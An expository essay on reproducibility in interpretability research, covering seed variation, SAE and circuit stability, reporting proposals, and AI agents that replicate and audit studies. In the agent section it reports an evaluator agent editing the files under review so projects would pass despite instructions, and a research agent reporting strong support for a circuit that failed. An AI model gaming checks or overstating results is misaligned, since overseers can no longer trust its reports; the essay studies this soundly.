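When a rerun uses a different model and gets a different result from the original, it is harder to tell why. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey added a direction representing a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations. He told the model that researchers can inject thoughts and asked whether it noticed one. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

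Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, got the same 20% from Llama 3.1 8B, a far less capable model. But its performance collapsed on closely related tasks, such as picking the injected concept from a list. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on the largest model of the same family, with injections tested at four layers. It tentatively attributes the ability to the way Anthropic trains its models.

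These two reruns are hard to reconcile. A model with a true success rate of 20% would almost never fail 400 times in a row, so chance can't explain the difference. If the ability depended on Anthropic's training, the small Llama shouldn't have it either. The prompts, the strength of the injection or the rule for counting a success may have differed. Running both teams' code on both models would help narrow down the cause.

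As a control, the third rerun, *Introspection or entropy?*, injected one concept, such as oceans, and asked the model whether it detected another, such as masquerades. Open models answered "yes" about as often for the wrong concept as for the right one, which suggests that the injection changes the answer without the model noticing which concept was injected. A researcher who had run such experiments objected in a comment that this was "a different introspection experiment". The rerun kept the injection on while the model wrote its answer, which makes words related to the concept more likely, whereas the researcher's own team switches it off first. The researcher confirmed the difference by reading the published code, which would have been impossible with only a description of the experiment.

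Outside researchers also cannot rerun studies of closed models on the original model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's main SAE results, but they had to use public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 because Anthropic keeps its models private. They extracted features and steered the model with them, so the basic findings carry over to another network. If they had failed, they could not have told whether the original results were wrong or specific to Claude.

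### Working on identical objects

Shared software and dictionaries remove some of these differences. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda created, loads public language models and lets researchers read or change their activations. Collections such as Gemma Scope provide shared dictionaries, and Neuronpedia has a page for each feature in many of them. For example, the page for feature 101,407 of one Llama 3.1 8B dictionary lists the feature's layer and source file, its label ("scientific study reviews"), the language model that wrote the label, and the most similar features. Two teams that cite this page are certain to mean the same direction in the same network. *CircuitKIT* (2026) attempts something similar for circuits, with one interface for finding them, testing them and using them to change a model.

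Everyone who uses a shared tool inherits its flaws. Examples include the single seed behind Gemma Scope and the search objective that would not run in Mahale's grid. The validation experiments for *CircuitKIT* use seed 42 unless their descriptions specify another. If every user kept that seed, their agreement would not show how much a circuit depends on the seed.

Shared tools also influence which models people study. *Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2*, a post on a personal blog, describes an attempt to reproduce emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns bad behaviour on one narrow topic starts to misbehave on others. The author chose Gemma 2 2B for its interpretability tools. After training, all 40 of the model's answers were harmless. Earlier researchers had found Gemma the most resistant of the model families they tried, so the model chosen for its tools was poorly suited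 to studying the effect.

Two teams can keep most of the benefit by sharing the network and the dictionary but each writing their own analysis code. Any disagreement between their results must then come from the code or the settings, and a bug in one team's code won't affect the other's results.

### Agents that do research and agents that check it

Writing separate code for every rerun is laborious, but AI agents can now do it. Tan argued in 2025 that agents such as Claude Code could already search for a circuit on request, so the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the results.

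Bai and colleagues, who include Tan, want every project to come in one standard format. It has a plan with the hypothesis and method, the code and data, a walkthrough that explains how to run them, and a report. In an earlier account of the work, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *MechEvalAgent*, also ask agents to keep a record of their detours, which human papers usually omit, because it reveals whether an agent revised its hypothesis when the evidence changed. An evaluating agent built on Claude Code then goes through a checklist with three parts:

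| Part | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| Coherence | compares the plan, code, results and conclusions with one another |
| Reproducibility | runs the code, then has the same model repeat the study in a fresh session without seeing the report; numbers must match within 5% |
| Generalizability | tries the finding on another model and on new data, and any new method on a similar task; one working example is enough |

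The evaluation covered 30 projects. In ten, a research agent replicated a known result, such as the Mary-and-John circuit. In another ten, it investigated an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were repositories by human researchers, including the one for Gurnee and colleagues' study of universal neurons. The evaluator checked each project three times, and a project passed an item only if it passed that item in all three checks.

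The consistency checks, which are part of coherence, failed 27.3% of the time on average, and the checks of execution quality failed 60% of the time. These figures don't estimate how often human papers fail, because AI agents produced two thirds of the projects and the team chose the human ones itself. Over the whole checklist, the human repositories passed 78.9% of items, the agents' replications 75.0% and the agents' open-ended projects 75.7%.

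One item accounts for most of the consistency failures. The first figure below follows from the average and the other four:

| Consistency check | Projects that failed |
|---|---|
| Conclusions match the recorded results | 3.3% |
| The code carries out every step of the plan | 23.3% |
| The effect is clearly not trivial | 6.7% |
| The report justifies its choices and conclusions | 23.3% |
| The report gives error bars or a significance test | 80% |

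Without the last row, the average is 14%. All 20 agent projects failed that item, compared with four of the ten human repositories.

The 60% is a poor guide to whether results hold up. It combines four questions about blocks of code: whether they run, whether they compute the right thing, whether they repeat earlier work and whether they serve the project's goal. Agents often hit an error early and fixed it in the next block, but the error still counts. The evaluator and the human experts also agreed on whether code repeated earlier work in only 30% to 40% of projects.

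Bai and colleagues also report that over 90% of projects failed at least one reproducibility item, but the pass rule makes this very likely. With ten items and three runs each, an evaluator that wrongly failed 5% of items at random in each run would fail a flawless project on at least one item about four times in five.

### A correlation of 0.66 and a circuit that did nothing

The acronym project is a clearer case of a result that didn't reproduce. García-Carrasco and others had found a circuit that lets GPT-2 complete phrases such as "Chief Executive Officer" with "CEO". A research agent tried to replicate it and reported a correlation of 0.66 between the logits of its circuit and those of the full model. When the evaluator repeated the agent's work, it found an overlapping circuit but a correlation of 0.72, and all three runs produced a mismatch.

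The cause was a single line of code in which the agent computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples, without saying so. The evaluator followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. The human expert who checked this project found no problem.

The full dataset gave a better score, so this error didn't undermine the circuit. If each example supplies one data point, a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples is compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 0.85, and 0.72 is well inside that range. A 5% tolerance is too strict for such a small sample. The evaluator caught an undisclosed choice, which matters because a later team would otherwise treat 0.66 as the figure to beat.

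The agent that replicated the Mary-and-John circuit made a worse mistake. Its report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, compared with the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported. On average, the circuit scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent had memorized the published conclusion during training. In another case, the agent's code for validating a circuit never ran the model. Tan explains that it only checked whether each component was on the list of permitted ones.

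### How far to trust the evaluator

The evaluator agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checklist items. When the team barred it from running code, agreement fell to about 45%, mostly because it gave too many projects failing marks. But the 80% includes all the items that both the evaluator and the experts passed. The experts found 87 problems and the evaluator found 118, with 67 in common, so the Jaccard index of the two lists is only 0.49. Of the 51 problems that only the evaluator found, perhaps 20 were about repeated code.

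The experts were three of the study's authors, and each project was checked by only one of them. They caught 20 problems that the evaluator missed. For example, one agent reported that a neuron had an effect of 0.13 across a whole task, but the figure came from the translation part alone.

In early runs, the evaluator edited the files it was checking so that a project would pass, although its instructions forbade this, and the team had to restrict its access. It also sometimes altered code that it should have copied exactly, and it tended to treat ambiguities in the checklist as reasons to pass a project.

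### More reruns and more findings to check

AI agents make reruns easier. The evaluator needed about an hour for a human repository, compared with 3.35 hours for an expert. Even three runs would take no expert time unless something failed. Agents could also do the repetitive work that most studies of circuits and dictionaries skip, such as trying ten seeds, new sentences or a second model.

But agents produce new findings just as easily, including false confirmations. Anyone counting replications of the Mary-and-John circuit, perhaps on a shared platform like those some researchers propose, would have counted the agent's report as a success. A false confirmation does more harm than a missing rerun because it discourages people from checking again. An evaluator built on the same model may also have memorized the published conclusion and may miss the same errors.

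Agents probably help when a rerun produces a number that another program can recompute, as with the acronym circuit. They are more likely to add to the unchecked findings when a rerun produces a judgement, such as whether the evidence supports a mechanism. Newer agents will make fewer coding errors than the ones in this study, but they may also write more convincing reports.

Nobody yet knows how often agents confirm false claims. All ten of Bai and colleagues' replication tasks came from well-established results, so an agent that always agreed with the literature would usually have been right. Researchers could measure the rate by adding claims that later work has overturned, without telling the agents which ones. The two permutation-network findings that Stander and colleagues could not replicate would be good candidates, provided the agents hadn't already read about them.

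## Proposals for reporting run-to-run variation

Authors could spare later teams some of this checking by rerunning their own experiments before they publish. Suppose a team tests two methods on a benchmark. Method A scores 0.62 and method B scores 0.66, and each method's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 from seed to seed. With $n$ runs of each method, the standard error of the gap between their averages is

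$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If 0.62 and 0.66 are the true averages, B really is better, but the team could still see A win by luck:

| Runs per method | Standard error of the gap | Chance that A comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.016 | under 1% |

With one run each, the standard error is nearly twice the gap of 0.04. The gap is clearly larger than the noise only with twenty runs.

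A team can also work backwards from the gap it hopes to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, which is 25 in this example. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, does the same calculation for a measured standard deviation of about 0.05. A gap of five percentage points needs 16 runs per method, three points need 44 and two points need 99. Almost nobody, it adds, runs a hundred. The $\sigma$ in the formula has to be the spread between complete runs, so error bars that a team computes from the test questions in one run are no substitute. Readers of the circuit benchmark MIB can't do this calculation from its main tables, which give no spread.

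### What authors would have to report

Several groups have proposed that interpretability researchers publish such figures as a matter of course. They ask for different things:

| Proposal | What authors report | Extra work | Passing mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | similarity of the features in separately trained dictionaries, by how often they are active | at least one more SAE | none |
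| Méloux and colleagues | overlap of circuits from resampled data, and the effect of settings | at least 100 resamples | average Jaccard index above 0.8 (tentative) |
| van der Ben and colleagues | five facts about how they scored descriptions, including a reliability figure | a few more scoring runs | ICC of 0.5, lift of 2 |
| Barez and colleagues | agreement across seeds, settings and paraphrases, plus four other qualities | repeated runs, interventions and human studies | none |
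| Lan and colleagues | the evidence and assumptions behind each claim | reviewers' time after publication | none |

For dictionaries, the breakdown by frequency is the most useful part of the request. Song and colleagues' best TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M had an average similarity between runs (PW-MCC) of about 0.80. Features active on fewer than about 54 tokens in a million, which made up a sixth of the dictionary, averaged about 0.73, while those active on more than 1,200 averaged 0.89. An auditor looking for a rare concept needs the figure for rare features. Song and colleagues also ask for shared synthetic tests in which the true features are known.

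PW-MCC compares only directions, so it would have missed the disagreement that Nelson and colleagues found between dictionaries with the same features but different ones active. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests also removing each feature in a matched pair, comparing the effects on the model's output, and reporting how many pairs pass that test alongside how many have similar directions. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of matched pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

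For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers draw at least 100 resampled datasets, search for a circuit with each, and publish the average Jaccard index between the circuits. A value of 0.8 means two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their connections. In their own experiments, seven of the eight combinations of model and task fall below 0.8, and the eighth reaches it only because its circuit is usually a single connection.

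Repeating a circuit search a hundred times need not take a hundred times the compute. Gradient-based methods such as EAP-IG score every connection on every input, then average the scores. A team that saves the scores for each input can repeat the averaging and selection on resampled data without running the model again, although measuring the error of each new circuit still takes model runs. The same approach does not work for ACDC, because it removes connections one at a time and each removal depends on the earlier ones.

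The threshold of 0.8 is harsh on small circuits, because replacing one connection lowers the index to 0.5 in a circuit of three connections but only to 0.98 in a circuit of 100. On the Mary-and-John task, the circuits for Llama Instruct had between 3 and 12 connections, depending on the settings. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found to be interchangeable would also fail the threshold, because their overlap was below 0.4 in the largest Pythia model studied.

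Méloux and colleagues also ask for the coefficient of variation of the circuit's error, which is the error's standard deviation divided by its mean. This figure is easy to misread, because a circuit whose output differs from the model's on 75% of inputs in every resample has a coefficient of zero. Authors would need to report the error itself as well.

Finally, they suggest that researchers disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. On the greater-than task in Llama Instruct, they changed how the search averages scores and what replaces the original activity. The new circuit had 10 connections and the reference circuit had 28, but the two shared only three. Each circuit's output differed from the model's on about a fifth of inputs. A reader who saw only one circuit would have no reason to suspect the other existed. They also suggest varying the strength of the intervention.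 In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was least predictable when the noise added to the input had an amplitude of about 0.2.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check and a checklist for scores that measure how well descriptions predict a feature's activity. In the check, a team repeats the scoring while changing one thing, by default the random draw of passages. To pass, a score needs an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of at least 0.5, and the lists of top features must overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. None of the four scores they tested reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws on either model. They describe passing as a minimum condition for comparing papers, not a guarantee that a score is valid.

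Their checklist has five fields:

- the text corpus
- the number of example passages and how the team selected them
- the number of draws
- the name and version of the explainer model
- at least one stability figure

It would have clearly shown some of the differences between the 2023 and 2026 figures for readable neurons, such as the change of explainer. But it has no field for the scorer or for the criterion of success, which may account for much of the jump. The fields cover what van der Ben and colleagues varied, and they used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout. Earlier work they cite found that smaller scorers give lower scores, so two papers could fill in all five fields identically and still not be comparable.

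Barez and colleagues put stability alongside four other dimensions: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, whether the components are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanation. They want authors to report all five, including the unfavourable ones. Under stability they add two measures to cross-seed agreement. One is for paraphrases:

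$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(s)}{\text{mean}(s^2)}$$

Here $s$ is the effect of removing the component, measured on each paraphrase of an input. If removing a head lowers the correct name's lead by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 on three paraphrases, the score is 0.97. If it lowers the lead by 1 on one paraphrase and raises it by 1 on another, the score is 0.

The other measure, for sensitivity to settings, is the gap between the best and worst result divided by the average. Trying more settings can widen the gap but never narrow it, so a team that tests twenty settings will usually look less reliable than a team that tests three. This gives teams a reason to test fewer settings. The measure also applies only to numerical results, so it would not capture the kind of flip that Mahale found, in which the same behaviour seemed to arise in early layers under some settings and late layers under others.

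### Reviewing that continues after publication

Extra seeds can't reveal every mistake. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from patients' descriptions. Auditors rerun the study with fresh seeds and new prompts and get similar results. They then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they instead measure the logit of "urgent" minus the logit of "not urgent", several components that had looked important turn out to have a negligible effect, so the original finding was wrong even though it was reproducible.

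They propose a public platform where researchers post material that doesn't fit into papers, such as failed replications, small corrections and unfinished experiments. Much of this material already exists but is hard to find. For example, one researcher reported in a forum comment that retesting the Mary-and-John circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method, recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. On the platform, recurring lessons would become guidelines that anyone could challenge and revise, as on Wikipedia.

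The most original part is a system that tracks the assumptions behind each claim. If an assumption turns out to be false, the system marks the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alerts the people who follow them. For example, after Chanin's audit of SAEBench concluded that two of the benchmark's measures were too unreliable to use, the system could have flagged every claim that relied on those measures to show one type of SAE was better.

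A platform would not remove the work of checking results. Stander and colleagues needed extensive effort to work out why their account of the permutation network differed from the earlier one, and a platform would have recorded that work without making it much shorter. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace the dependencies and rerun code, with people verifying the results. They built a small example in which a language model reads an explanation of a circuit and looks for evidence on a list of points. Given a toy explanation of the Mary-and-John circuit, the model found evidence for most of the points, but no evidence that anyone had tried several initialisations. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform depends on active users, which it does not yet have.

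### What happened in reinforcement learning

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning had a similar argument about seeds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms. There are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, and the p-value varies widely between them, so its exact value matters less than the spread between runs. At the time, many papers averaged fewer than five runs, and some reported only the best ones.

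Henderson and colleagues suggested that power analysis, the kind of calculation at the start of this section, could give a general idea of how many runs are needed, but they did not recommend a number. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) took up that suggestion the following year. Practice changed more slowly, and according to *Let's Play Again* (2019), many researchers still trained a few candidate models and reported a summary of their scores. The paper warned that choosing which seeds to report can bias a result.

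*Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) estimates that reliably finding the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds for each algorithm and task, and concludes that this is too much computation for the field. It recommends experiments that explain how an algorithm behaves, rather than comparisons that look for the best one.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, illustrates current practice among careful researchers. Its team ran 20 seeds on eight tasks and compared the results with those from three seeds. With three seeds, the methods' uncertainty ranges overlapped for most of training and their ranking was unclear. The average width of the range fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, so the team judged that seeds beyond five add little on most tasks. The main paper reports results from ten seeds.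 On two tasks the range was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs had happened to agree. A team that estimates $\sigma$ from three runs can therefore badly underestimate how many runs it needs.

These are individual papers, so they don't establish what share of the field improved. They do suggest that pointing out the problem wasn't enough to make large numbers of seeds normal, as one would expect when each seed takes as much compute as the first. In interpretability, resampling the data for a circuit search or drawing new passages for a feature takes little compute. Training another SAE for a large model takes much more, and retraining the model itself is usually out of the question. The checks that need little compute are the most likely to become routine.

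Lan and colleagues cite a different precedent, MIAME, a 2001 standard for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. It lists the minimum information that other scientists need to interpret, reproduce and compare such experiments. Like the checklist for descriptions of features, it sets no minimum score for results. Lan and colleagues describe MIAME's requirements, along with similar standards in medicine and software, but they give no evidence that published results became more reproducible afterwards. The example shows that standards can be written for a young technology, but without such evidence it doesn't show that the standards help.

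### Whether standards come too early

One objection is that stable explanations may not exist. If several circuits explain a behaviour equally well, or several dictionaries reconstruct the same activity, requiring every run to agree would be demanding the impossible. Song and colleagues reply that an average similarity of about 0.80 is attainable and that partial stability is worth measuring. This reply is reasonably convincing for dictionaries, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that even the unstable features tend to fall in the same low-dimensional space from run to run. Some of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from describing that space in different ways. Song and colleagues list measures based on such spaces, and on what features do, as future work.

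The objection is stronger against requiring a minimum overlap than against reporting the overlap. A threshold of 0.8 would penalize researchers for redundancy in the network, which they can't remove. From a reported overlap of 0.4, readers learn only that another search would probably return a rather different circuit. Méloux and colleagues make the same distinction, arguing that the instability is large enough to matter for reporting whatever its cause, but stressing that their threshold is tentative.

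Another objection is that the field is too young for formal requirements, which could lock in today's methods and discourage people from trying unusual ones. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from starting out free-form, but think this one now has enough experience to begin standardising. They want minimal guidelines that anyone can revise, and argue that starting early will bring disagreements into the open. They also respond to the worry that techniques change too fast to standardise, arguing that general approaches such as activation patching and steering will last, much as good programming habits have outlived particular tools.

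The recent history of interpretability measures gives reasons both for and against requiring common ones. SAEBench was a careful attempt at common measures, and within about a year one of its co-authors advised researchers to drop two of them. Had conferences made those measures compulsory in 2025, researchers would have spent a year optimising noise. But the audit behind that advice was possible only because many people were using the same measures. A guideline handles this better than a fixed rule, provided someone keeps it up to date.

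Song and colleagues accept that features from a single run are valuable for early exploration, and ask for quantified stability only when authors claim something more, such as a causal mechanism or evidence that a model is safe. This distinction is sensible, but a feature that someone finds while browsing one dictionary can later appear in another paper as an established fact. Labelling single-run findings as such would take almost no effort and would be useful despite most disagreements about stability thresholds.

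Practical scores also vary between runs. In Chanin's audit, different seeds produced different winners on several of SAEBench's measures, and the arithmetic of methods A and B applies to a steering score as much as to any other. This is one reply to those who argue that practical success is enough, and that if adding a feature's direction makes a model write about bread, it hardly matters whether another dictionary contains the same feature. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define success and check that the test resembles real use.

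The objection has force for someone using a single dictionary for a practical task. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, practical usefulness and reproducible features did not always go together. A developer may need only a useful dictionary, but a researcher who publishes a list of a model's features is claiming that those features are reproducible.

Song and colleagues also respond to the complaint that worrying about individual features distracts from understanding circuits and concepts. They argue that a circuit built from shifting features is suspect, but this is too strong, since Makou and colleagues found circuits with different connections that performed the same function. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve the equations of physics, reports that its measure of where causal effects are concentrated stayed stable across retrained networks, although the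 features of separately trained SAEs did not match well. The two comparisons vary different seeds, so the result doesn't settle the question, but it is a reason to measure the stability of the specific claim a paper makes. For a claim that induction heads do the copying, this means checking whether induction heads turn up again, even if the other connections change.

Finally, the field might converge on reliable methods by itself. Song and colleagues think this would happen eventually, but that shared measures would speed it up because authors under-report instability even for widely used methods. The experience of reinforcement learning supports their claim about speed. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still found that few published comparisons of SAE types rigorously account for differences between seeds.

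### When stability becomes the target

Authors who must publish a stability score will try to raise it, and stability is easy to raise dishonestly or by accident. Two SAEs trained from the same seed on the same data in the same order will match almost perfectly. A circuit search that ignored the model and always returned the same 100 connections would have a Jaccard index of 1.

Some proposals go further and recommend making stability a goal of the method. Song and colleagues already tune their SAEs by PW-MCC. Méloux and colleagues suggest that future searches could penalise connections whose importance varies across inputs. This would probably make circuits more repeatable, but it could also exclude connections that matter only for some inputs. In the Mary-and-John task, for example, the mechanism depends partly on which name comes first, so the search could consistently return a circuit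 that lacks the parts that handle only one order.

The safeguard is to report stability alongside measures on which trivial solutions score poorly. For a circuit, that means error on new inputs. For a dictionary, it means reporting reconstruction error and the number of live features along with the share of features that match across seeds. The weight penalty that Jedryszek and Crook tried raised the share of matching features far more than their number, because it killed most of the dictionary's features. They disclosed this, so readers can judge the trade-off, but a simple rule about reporting seeds would have allowed them to report only the share.

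Running the same procedure on a network with random weights would also help, because any stability that remains there must come from the procedure.

### Uptake in 2026

Some authors already report variation between runs, though no rule requires it. *PhysSAE* trains three SAEs for each network. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which studies image models, repeats each search 20 times at five sample sizes. The overlap between circuits rose with every increase in sample size, from 8 images to 128. Méloux and colleagues had left open how much of the instability more data could remove, and this result suggests that it removes some, at least in image models. *CIRCUS* (2026), which combines searches under many settings, sorts connections into a core, a contingent group and noise. Its author notes that the frequencies hold only for the settings tried.

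These papers repeat their runs, but they summarise the results differently:

| Source | What varies | What the authors report |
|---|---|---|
| *PhysSAE* | SAE seed | average and median similarity under one-to-one matching; share above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Jedryszek and Crook | SAE seed | average similarity to the closest feature; share above 0.7; share that pass a stricter two-way match |
| *Seeing Through Circuits* | repeated searches | average Jaccard index for each class of image |
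| *CIRCUS* | search settings | how often each connection survives |

Even the first two rows aren't interchangeable. Suppose two dictionaries have two features each. The first dictionary's features have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to feature X in the second, and both have a similarity of 0.1 to feature Y. One-to-one matching can use X only once, so the best average is (0.9 + 0.1)/2, or 0.50. If each feature is matched to its closest counterpart, the averages are 0.80 in one direction and 0.50 in the other, which gives 0.65 overall. A reader who compared 0.50 with 0.65 would conclude that the second score came from a more consistent pair of dictionaries, although both came from the same pair.

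Conferences could settle on one measure, but so far little obliges researchers to follow the proposals. Méloux and colleagues published theirs in the proceedings of ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, and ICML also lists the paper by van der Ben and colleagues, but acceptance doesn't require other researchers to follow the advice. Also in 2026, Lan and colleagues found no approach to auditing interpretability research that was both widely accepted and consistently enforced.

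Authors can avoid much of the disagreement by publishing the output of every run as well as a summary. With three dictionaries or 20 circuits to download, a later team can compute PW-MCC, a share above any threshold, or a measure developed later. It can also check whether a particular feature or connection recurs, which an average doesn't show. Storing the outputs costs little compared with training, and the authors have already paid for the runs.
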